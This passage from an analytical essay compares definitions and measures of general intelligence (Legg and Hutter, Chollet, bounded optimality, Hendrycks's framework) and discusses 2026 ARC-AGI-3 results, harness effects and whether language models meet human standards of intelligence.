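| Able to run any program, given unlimited time and memory | Probably, with pencil and paper, but so are very simple systems |
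| Able to learn every computable pattern from examples | No, if a program could describe how humans learn |
| Able to do well in every environment with limited resources | No, and both sides agree |

Much of the argument is therefore about what "general" means. LeCun won't call an ability general unless it covers nearly everything, while Hassabis will if it covers a lot. Ordinary usage is closer to Hassabis's, since we call doctors general practitioners even though they don't perform brain surgery. In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun was happy to speak of "human-level intelligence" instead, which suggests that he objects mainly to the word. He also values the ability to learn as much as Hassabis does, and calls adaptability "the hallmark of true intelligence" in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

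There are also factual disagreements. Experiments could show how well people learn tasks unlike anything their ancestors faced, and how much better a specialised AI system does than a general one with the same resources. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to do better, and they argue that different AIs should fold our proteins and our laundry. They cite AlphaFold, which set a new standard of accuracy in predicting protein structures after its developers designed and trained it for that task. They also cite *negative transfer*, in which training a model on several tasks at once makes it worse at some of them.

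This evidence shows that specialising often helps, but not how much performance a system loses by being general. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share a structure. They don't compare AlphaFold with a general system that had the same resources.

Even this disagreement is partly about what "general" means. Some AI models send each query to a specialised part of the model. Goldfeder and colleagues treat these models as evidence for specialisation because each part has its own job. Legg and Hutter would look only at what the whole model achieves, and could call it general if it did well at many tasks.

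### The table of failed definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues think that a definition of AI's long-term goal must describe something achievable, not contradict itself, and provide a clear way to measure progress. They apply these conditions to several well-known definitions, including ones from OpenAI, the AI researcher François Chollet, and teams led by Dan Hendrycks and Meredith Morris.

| Definition | Proposed by | Verdict |
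|---|---|---|
| Matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Hendrycks's team | Not consistent |
| Doing almost any cognitive task that humans can do | Hassabis | Not consistent |
| Acquiring new skills efficiently | Chollet | Not consistent |
| Doing a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Morris's team | Not feasible |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible |
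| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Not assessable |

The paper's table lists OpenAI's definition a second time, marked "Not Consistent" and credited to Morris's team. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some definitions fail in more than one way, which may explain the second entry, but the credit looks like a mistake.

The charge of inconsistency depends on assuming that "general" has to mean "universal". Goldfeder and colleagues argue that this point matters because researchers who believe humans are general may aim only to imitate them. That is a sensible warning about research goals, but it doesn't make the definitions contradictory.

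They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because it covers every computable environment, and no agent with finite resources could have strong ability in all of them. But Legg and Hutter defined a scale rather than a goal, and even a near-maximum score on it doesn't require strong ability in every environment.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that if an agent divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each would approach zero. This would be a problem for an agent that had to prepare for every task separately and in advance, but an agent that can learn may instead use its energy on the task it faces. They also complain that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability, but in many environments, such as the game with biased coins, an agent can't collect much reward unless it adapts.

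They would have had a better case if they had marked the definition "Not Assessable". They quote Legg and Hutter's admission that there are practical challenges to turning universal intelligence into an effective test. Another problem is that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### Does "anything important" bring human standards back?

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). They define SAI as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The system doesn't need all these skills at the start. They propose to measure SAI by how quickly the system learns new skills.

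Taken literally, "any task" makes SAI infeasible. An adult who understands noughts and crosses never has to lose, so no machine can play it better, though one could play faster. The paper's abstract has a narrower version, "anything important that we can do", which avoids this problem, but someone must decide what is important. Someone must also decide which tasks that humans can't do have "utility", since only those count. Goldfeder and colleagues added this condition to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks. They leave utility undefined, mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, and say that the choice makes little difference to their arguments.

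Suppose one system takes a day to learn a new language and ten days to learn a surgical procedure, while another takes ten days for the language and one for the procedure. Which system adapts faster overall depends on how much languages and surgery matter. Legg and Hutter also have to choose weights, but they base theirs on the length of programs, while the weights for SAI would be based on what people value.

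The definition of SAI therefore depends on human standards in two ways, since human performance sets the level that the system has to exceed and human interests determine which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues never called SAI general, so they avoid the inconsistency they find in other definitions. Human standards are also appropriate in a goal for engineers, who build AI for people to use. But they make SAI a poor substitute for a definition like Legg and Hutter's, which is meant to apply to any mind, including one that cares about nothing that humans find important.

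## Does reaching goals show intelligence, or must cost and experience count too?

Reaching goals is good evidence of intelligence only when we know what resources the agent used and how much help it started with. A billionaire can get most things done without being clever, and a machine with a big enough table of answers could hold a conversation without working anything out. Several researchers have proposed definitions that also count resources or experience. None of these definitions requires an agent to do well in every environment. One of them, bounded optimality, still defines an ideal agent, but one that could run on a real computer.

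### Money, muscle and robots

A billion dollars would help someone reach most of their goals in almost any country, and so would a powerful robot they could sit inside and drive. Neither would make them more intelligent, yet both seem to count as gains if intelligence is defined as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Animals raise the same problem. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, mentions viruses that infect several species, tardigrades (microscopic animals that can survive freezing and high pressure), and jumping spiders, which vary their movements to suit their prey. All of them cope with varied conditions, but he says people usually credit them with little or no intelligence. The spiders are a poor example, because choosing a method of attack to suit the prey is what a goal-based definition is meant to count as intelligent.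 Tardigrades are a better example, because they survive through their physical traits rather than by making decisions.

The best reply is that Legg and Hutter's formal measure scores only the agent's policy and treats money and bodies as part of the environment. Scoring the billionaire would mean testing her way of making decisions in every computable environment. She would have no fortune in nearly all of them, and where she did have one, every other agent tested there would get the same fortune. Likewise, the man in the robot scores the same as he would outside it.

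This reply works for the formula, but readers couldn't infer it from the informal definition. It also leaves awkward cases, such as a memorised railway timetable, which is part of the policy even though it helps in far fewer situations than a billion dollars would. The formula also ignores how much computation a policy uses, so a policy gets the same score whether it runs on a phone or needs the entire output of a power station.

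### A child who doesn't want the prize

In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could take a treat immediately or wait and get more. Chen points out that a child who dislikes marshmallows would be an outlier, because the same reward doesn't motivate everyone equally. Similarly, he says that in a puzzle game an AI may aim only for a high score, while a person may give up some points to have more fun. Another example is a clever child who gets bored by an intelligence test and ticks boxes at random.

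One can reply that the tester should have offered a reward the child wanted, such as another hour of television. That makes sense when testing people, but it doesn't fix the formula, which scores the agent's policy as it is. A policy that ignores the reward scores badly, however well the agent could have done if it had cared. One could instead define intelligence by what the agent would achieve if it tried, but then the observer needs to know something about the agent besides its behaviour. Psychologists have the same difficulty, since an IQ score means little unless the person made an effort.

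Chen has another objection to definitions based on reward. If we judge agents by their reward at every step, greedy agents look best, and a child who waits for a larger reward looks foolish. If we judge them by the final total, we can't tell whether the child waited because of foresight or by luck. The first half of this objection doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, which adds up rewards over time. The second half is a good reason not to rely on a single test. About half of all guessers will get one two-way choice right, but fewer than one in a million will get twenty right in a row.

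### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every possible sensible typed conversation of a certain length. Their machine finds a conversation on the list that begins exactly like the current one and types the next line. Block thought the machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster, however well it talked.

The list would be too long to store. A keyboard with 30 characters can produce about 10^1,477 different strings of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones alone would still be far too many.

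The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the table's size is irrelevant. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he argues that the table shows that an unintelligent system can produce the right outputs, and that how big such a system has to be is a separate question. He adds that language models have shown it can be much smaller than the universe. This last claim assumes that language models aren't intelligent, which is what people are debating.

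His account of how we recognise intelligence is more persuasive. A quick look is normally enough to tell that fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but not for someone who knows that people have been making many convincing fakes. Similarly, good answers from a person without a phone are strong evidence of thinking, but the same answers from a machine may not be, because we know that the machine got its abilities differently.

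Legg and Hutter accept that a table could be intelligent, and a table of AIXI's early actions can come close to the top of their scale. A defender might say that somebody had to work out the entries, so the table only records earlier intelligence. That is surely right, but it means accepting Maudlin's point that the credit belongs to whoever made the table. Where the success came from then matters as well as the success itself.

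### An oracle with no goals

In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks credit language models with general intelligence. To the objection that these models don't set their own goals, they replied, as quoted by Daily Nous, that a system could be like the Oracle of Delphi, giving accurate answers only when someone asks, and still be intelligent. If they are right, it seems odd to define intelligence as success at reaching goals, because the oracle doesn't have any.

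But Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require an agent to want its reward. An environment can consist of questions, with rewards for correct answers, and the oracle would do very well there. It would score almost nothing in environments where it had to act without being asked, such as a house threatened by a rising river. This difference in scores seems about right.

Will Conner, another commenter on the Daily Nous post, objects that the reply is too quick. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires carrying knowledge from one domain to another, forming new goals in new situations, and pursuing them flexibly. Examples of things people would call intelligent, such as an alien that communicates only by radio, don't show that those things have *general* intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the argument, though Conner doesn't claim the conclusion is false.

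An oracle is also closer to being an agent than it seems. Someone could ask it every minute what to do next and follow its answers. Together they would pursue goals over months, and most of the skill would be the oracle's. Whether the oracle can pursue goals depends partly on what else we count as part of it.

### Stanovich's objection

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that intelligence tests leave out a large part of what people need in order to reach their goals. He calls the missing part *rationality*, by which he means believing what the evidence supports and acting in ways that get you what you want.

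In 2008, he and Richard West published a series of experiments on American university students, using scores on the SAT, a college admission test, to measure cognitive ability. Many well-known biases had almost no correlation with these scores. One was the *framing effect*. When researchers tell one group that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients and tell another that 400 of the 600 will die, the groups tend to choose differently, though the facts are the same. Students with high scores were about as susceptible to this as the others. Another was *myside bias*, the habit of judging evidence more favorably when it supports one's own opinion. High scorers were also no better at ignoring *sunk costs*, money they had already spent and couldn't get back.

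Other biases did correlate with ability. For example, students with high scores were better at judging whether an argument was valid when they disbelieved its conclusion. Stanovich and West suggested that cognitive ability helps mainly once people notice that a problem needs careful thought. People taking an intelligence test know they should think hard, but in ordinary life they often get no such cue.

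The participants were all students, so their abilities varied less than the general public's, which tends to weaken correlations. That can't be the whole explanation, because similar students showed clear correlations for other biases. But a much broader test of rational thinking, published by Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak in 2016, correlated fairly strongly with cognitive ability. Rational thinking and cognitive ability are probably distinct but related.

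Stanovich wants psychologists to use "intelligence" only for what intelligence tests measure. If the word also covers good judgment, people can't easily describe someone as intelligent but irrational, although they often meet such people. He was criticising broad definitions within psychology, such as Sternberg's, but his argument applies even more strongly to Legg and Hutter's definition. Their measure is an agent's expected reward, which doesn't distinguish a failure to think from an inability to think.

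Legg and Hutter could accept this. The kind of failure that limits a machine may not matter to someone who wants to know what it will achieve. But it probably matters to anyone trying to improve the machine, because a system that can reason well but seldom does needs a different fix from one that can't reason.

### Dividing by resources

*What is Intelligence?*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from Legg and Hutter's informal definition and calls the ability that definition describes *optimisation power*, an agent's power to shape the world to its preferences. If two agents have the same power but one needs far fewer resources, that one seems to be working more intelligently. Muehlhauser therefore suggests defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used. He credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder,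 who called it "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Yudkowsky had earlier suggested measuring an agent's optimisation power by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it brought about. A smaller share means more optimisation power. If the share is one in 1,024, the agent has shown ten bits of optimisation power, because halving 1,024 ten times gives one.

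Dividing reward by resources gives Block's table a very low score, because the table needs more matter than the universe contains. But a ratio favours small agents. Suppose one agent earns 0.6 of the available reward using 1,000 units of energy, and a much simpler one earns 0.06 using 10 units. The simpler agent earns a tenth of the reward but has ten times the ratio. An agent that does nothing would use almost no energy, so its ratio could be enormous in any environment that gives full reward regardless of what the agent does.

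One could avoid this by giving every agent the same budget, or by subtracting a penalty for resources instead of dividing by them, which Muehlhauser mentions as a step towards a more precise definition. Someone would then have to set the budget or the penalty, and decide how much electricity is worth an hour of waiting. Muehlhauser calls his definition imprecise and would give more weight to goals and environments that people care about, such as doing science in our solar system rather than surviving inside a black hole. The definition requires breadth but not success everywhere, and it sets no obvious upper limit on intelligence.

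### The best program for the machine

Russell, whose definition of intelligence covers *E. coli*, had worked on the problem of limited resources long before *Human Compatible*. In 1995, he and Devika Subramanian proposed that designers should aim for *bounded optimality*. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments it has to deal with:

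best program = the *l* in L(M) that maximises V(*l*, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of environments, and V is the program's expected performance. Computation time affects V because the environment can change while the program runs.

Suppose letters pass a sorting machine at one a second. One program reads 98% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds over each, so it misses every other letter and sorts only 49% correctly. Another takes half a second and gets 90% right. If these are the only two programs available, the faster one is bounded optimal. On a machine that runs twice as fast, the slower program keeps up with the letters and becomes the better choice.

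A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. This gives bounded optimality an advantage over AIXI, which no computer can run. The best program is also defined for particular environments, so it doesn't matter that no agent could be the best in all of them. In practice, finding the best program may be hopeless. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, under which a program needs only to do as well as the best one when given a machine faster by some fixed factor.

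If bounded optimality defines intelligence, however, a thermostat could meet the ideal while a supercomputer falls short. The thermostat's chip may already be running the best possible program for that chip, while the supercomputer's program is probably far from the best for its hardware. To say that the supercomputer is more intelligent, we would have to go back to comparing what the two machines achieve. Bounded optimality is more useful for setting an engineer's goal on given hardware than for ranking minds with different hardware.

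### Adapting with too little knowledge

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He considers a system to be working under these conditions if its processing power is limited, tasks can arrive at any time and need an answer before it has considered everything, and it has to be open to problems nobody prepared it for.

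A taxi driver who finds the usual road closed has to choose another route quickly, without knowing how bad the traffic is elsewhere. A navigation program with a complete map, perfect traffic data and unlimited time would find the shortest route, but under Wang's definition this wouldn't take intelligence. Wang observes that most people don't consider an ordinary sorting program intelligent, even though it is useful. By his definition it isn't, because it already has everything it needs. AIXI isn't intelligent by this standard either, because it has unlimited computing power.

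Wang's idea of adaptation is the most complete break with the universal standard. As Chen explains, adaptation in this sense is more a matter of effort than of outcome. It means making full use of the available knowledge and resources, which doesn't guarantee success. "Full use" still weakly implies an optimum, but one that depends on the system's own circumstances.

According to Chen, a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis asked researchers and engineers about nine definitions, and Wang's was the most popular, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. Chen thinks that defining intelligence as adaptation puts too much weight on reacting to present conditions and too little on planning for future ones. This doesn't seem a strong objection to Wang, since a driver who is short of time and information has every reason to plan ahead. A bigger problem is that the definition doesn't explain how to compare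 two systems that both adapt. Wang requires a good definition to give some guidance about degrees of intelligence, but his gives very little.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because designers can produce it by building their own knowledge into a system or giving it unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. We can't infer this about a chess program. The intelligence was in the researchers who wrote it, and Chollet thinks people often confuse the process of intelligence with what it produces.

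He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ over curricula of p · GD / (P + E)]

The tasks come from a chosen *scope*, such as the things that humans can learn. For each task, ω is how much we value it and θ is the level of skill that the system has to reach. A *curriculum* is a course of experience that would bring the system to that level, and p is its probability. The other three terms compare amounts of information, using description complexity:

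- *Generalisation difficulty* (GD) is the share of the shortest solution that one can't get from the shortest program that does best on the training examples.
- *Priors* (P) are the share of the solution that the system contained at the start.
- *Experience* (E) is the relevant new information in the data that the system receives, as a proportion of the solution. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it turns up later.

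Suppose ω, θ and p are all 1, the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and the training examples leave 50 of those bits unexplained, so GD is 0.5. Two learners reach the same skill, and both start with 20 of the 100 bits. The quick learner needs another 30 bits from its training, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slow learner has to see the same information repeatedly, so its experience adds up to 80 bits and it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

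The *Nature* commentary takes the opposite view of slow learners when it answers the common objection that language models need vastly more data than children do. As Daily Nous quotes the reply, a chess master who took ten years to reach that level "is just as good a chess player" as one who took a year. This is true of how well they play, but most people would guess that the faster learner is more intelligent and would master the next game sooner.

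Chollet's formula doesn't do everything he wants. If designers put the whole solution into a system, its priors are 1 and it needs no experience, so in this example it scores 0.5, the same as the slow learner. A machine like Block's would score lower for having its answers built in, but not zero, and its size would not affect its score. Because the formula uses description complexity, it is also incomputable and depends to some extent on the reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's does.

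Intelligence in Chollet's sense is always relative to a scope of tasks, so it doesn't require universal performance. A system only has to reach a chosen level of skill, though he also gives a version in which that level is the best possible one. Both versions use the shortest solution as an ideal for measuring the agent, but the agent doesn't have to match it.

### What Chollet's tests show now

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. To keep priors roughly equal, the puzzles rely on things humans seem to know from very early in life, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

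The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small interactive games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ten people try each game for the first time, and the second-best sets the standard. On each level, the AI's score is that person's number of actions divided by the AI's, and then squared. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs fewer gets no more than 100%. Later levels count for more.

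People solved all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score in the first figures, at 0.37%, and a revision in April gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50%. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Score reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With saved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March (revised in April) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
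| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures are from Faisal (2026), a news report in *ARC Prize 2026* on results the foundation released on 4 December. OpenAI itself produced the 38.3% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

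Astra's result is impressive by Chollet's own standard, at least within the games. ARC Prize found that it took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less because Astra needed fewer actions. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is demanding, but it covers only human skills. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, the foundation also cautions that a near-perfect score in these closed environments doesn't prove that Astra has reached that point.

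Counting actions measures only part of what Chollet calls experience, because it leaves out what a model learned before the game began. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results only suggest that some of Opus 5's skill on ARC-AGI-3 came from training on similar puzzles, since nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained.

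### Where does the measured system end?

GPT-6 Astra got its two scores on the same day with different *harnesses*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, also saves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

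Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the higher score. But the harness can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the similar settings described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). (That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, so OpenAI presumably tripled a different starting figure.) Good memory seems to have been necessary for the 99.9% score, but Sol had it too, so the rest of the improvement probably came from the model.

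Some harnesses do supply the intelligence themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness that researchers wrote by hand for a game they knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's way of separating such harnesses from acceptable ones. He rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge about its format, and he accepts general settings available to every customer if the company reports them and their cost.

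This is a sensible rule, and the formal theory supports it. In Legg and Hutter's terms, a model that loses its reasoning after every move follows a different policy from one that keeps it, so the two are different agents and can have different scores. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players keep their train of thought between moves.

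Efficiency is harder to measure than success here, because the result depends on which resources and experience are counted. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost of each task, on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems efficiently, but it leaves out the cost of training the model. Chollet's formula can account for training, but someone has to decide when the system starts. The text a language model was trained on counts as experience if the system starts before training, while what the model learned from that text counts as priors if the system starts afterward. The same question applies to people, since a newborn has the benefit of evolution and an adult player has had decades of practice with objects, rules and games. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count evolution or that practice against them.

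## Can people, animals and machines be measured on one scale?

A person and a machine can get the same score on the same test without the score meaning the same thing. Someone who solves difficult number puzzles can probably also plan a journey and follow a legal argument, because these abilities tend to go together in people. They may not go together in language models or crows, and the only way to find out is to test many of each.

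A common scale also needs a rule for weighing one ability against another. Machines differ from people in their strengths far more than people differ from one another, so the choice of rule can decide whether a machine or a person scores higher.

### When the same score means different things

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if people with the same ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose an arithmetic test consists of long word problems in English. Two pupils are equally good at arithmetic, but one of them only began learning English last year and will probably score lower. For pupils still learning English, the test measures English as well as arithmetic, so it can't fairly compare them with native speakers.

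A test can overestimate or underestimate a machine's ability. For example, suppose people's scores on a puzzle test match their reasoning ability, so a person with an ability of 70 scores 70. A company has trained its model on thousands of similar puzzles, which adds 30 points to its score regardless of how well it reasons. A model with an ability of 40 would also score 70. If the puzzles were pictures and the model had poor vision, its score might be too low instead.

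To find out whether a test measures the same thing in two groups, psychologists check whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in both groups, and whether one group finds particular questions unexpectedly hard. They need results from many members of each group, so one machine's score can't show whether the test works for machines.

In 2003, long before language models, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program that scored around the human average on several IQ tests, though it could do nothing else. When the psychologist Douglas Detterman later challenged AI researchers to let their systems take IQ tests, Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied with a 2012 article, "IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet".

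Language models now beat the average person on IQ-style tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that solving such puzzles may go along with some wider ability, but only "in one species". A high score is therefore much weaker evidence of wider ability in a machine than in a person.

Some evidence suggests the link is weaker in models. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the first two versions of Chollet's ARC puzzles with results on LMArena, where people choose between the models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles often did no better with users. Puzzle scores also didn't predict performance on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting information from text. The first comparison doesn't prove much, because popularity isn't the same as ability, but the second is more worrying for anyone who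 uses puzzles to measure general competence.

### Scoring models on human abilities

One way to reduce this problem is to test many abilities directly instead of inferring them from a few puzzles. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists developed from the correlations between human test scores. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

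Ten broad abilities each count for a tenth of the total score, and each is divided into narrower abilities with their own points. Reasoning, for example, gets two points for deduction, four for finding a rule from examples, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. One question about other people's beliefs is whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy.

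The framework describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting fixed questions. Evaluators can use the best tests available, so different evaluators could give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models as follows.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
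| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, a category that includes tasks as simple as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide this weakness by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that take weeks.

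In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that the later GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory with suitable software around it, but strongly doubts that it would reach 100%. Several models have since overtaken GPT-5.4, so the 57% shouldn't be taken as a description of current AI.

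The framework is useful for finding an AI model's weaknesses, but the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model wasn't designed to list all the parts a mind needs. It can leave out an ability that all healthy adults share about equally, and a machine could lack that ability and still do well on every test. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

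How people would score is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. A deaf professor would lose most or all of the ten points for auditory processing, though nobody would conclude she was less generally intelligent than her colleagues.

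In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) criticise earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own framework depends on humans throughout, although one of them, Shane Legg, had helped devise universal intelligence as a measure that didn't. It would give AI systems the same tasks, under the same conditions, as a large, representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school or the equivalent. The questions would be private so that developers couldn't train on them. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample a system beats in each of ten faculties.

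Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties differ from Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues include attention, social cognition and *metacognition*, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and they treat speed separately. Memory is one of their faculties, while working memory and long-term memory make up three of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities. With equal weights, memory would therefore count for one-tenth of the total on the first list and three-tenths on the second. Both groups drew on decades of research into human cognition, so that research evidently doesn't settle how to divide up a mind.

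Comparing a system with real people is a clear improvement, but the percentages are easy to misread. If scores followed bell curves and every two faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten faculties, so a system that achieved this would be unusual by human standards. The percentages also can't show how far a system is above the best person in the sample. The framework is still a proposal, and the paper's example profiles are hypothetical.

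### How much should a weakness count?

Burnell and colleagues avoid giving a total score. Hendrycks and colleagues give one but admit that it could mislead, because a system could score 90% while being unable to store any memories, a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores and compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build this idea into the total. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so he uses a family of averages in which a setting, *p*, controls how far this can happen:

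average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Two scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. Fourati's final score is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

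He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table. His method combines the same answers differently, which lowers GPT-5's total to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

Fourati thinks the lower figures are more realistic and points out that they are closer to the models' scores on some hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the second version of ARC, depending on the setting. This is weak support, because a model's score depends on how hard the puzzles are, and a test with easier puzzles would have matched the higher total.

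Zero scores are also a problem, because the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used 1% instead, the result would have been about 39%. Almost nobody would care whether a model's ability to store memories was 1% or a tiny fraction of that, yet the difference more than doubles the result. He is right that a serious weakness should count for more than it does in an ordinary average, but we can't use his formula to determine how much more.

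### Do language models meet the standard for people?

In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks asked whether language models would count as generally intelligent by the standard people apply to one another, rather than calculating a score. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence in their argument. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think leading models have reached the first two levels, and few people reach the third.

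We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we don't require them to know everything or never make mistakes. Chen and his colleagues argue that large language models (LLMs) have now provided more evidence of this kind than most individuals ever do. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Johnson.

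This is a good argument against requiring perfection, but we rely on knowing that the other person is human more than it implies. If we hear that a woman won a mathematics olympiad, we can safely assume that she could also find someone to redecorate her bathroom and make sure they finished. The medal is good evidence of this only because of what we know about people in general, so it would be much weaker evidence of a model's other abilities.

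When GPT-5.4 was a leading model, Todd listed things that models did worse than almost all humans, including managing a project lasting more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, dealing with someone trying to cheat them, and knowing how confident to be. He added that children could beat them at Pokémon. Some of this may no longer be true, given how quickly models improved at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 later that year. But the list still shows that skill at olympiad-level mathematics didn't guarantee those other abilities.

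Chen and his colleagues could reply that they rely on more than a single medal. Models have directly demonstrated abilities in mathematics, languages, science, programming and conversation, so nobody needs to infer them from an IQ score. This makes their case much stronger than one based on IQ tests, but it supports conclusions only about the kinds of task that people have tested, and most of Todd's examples were of other kinds.

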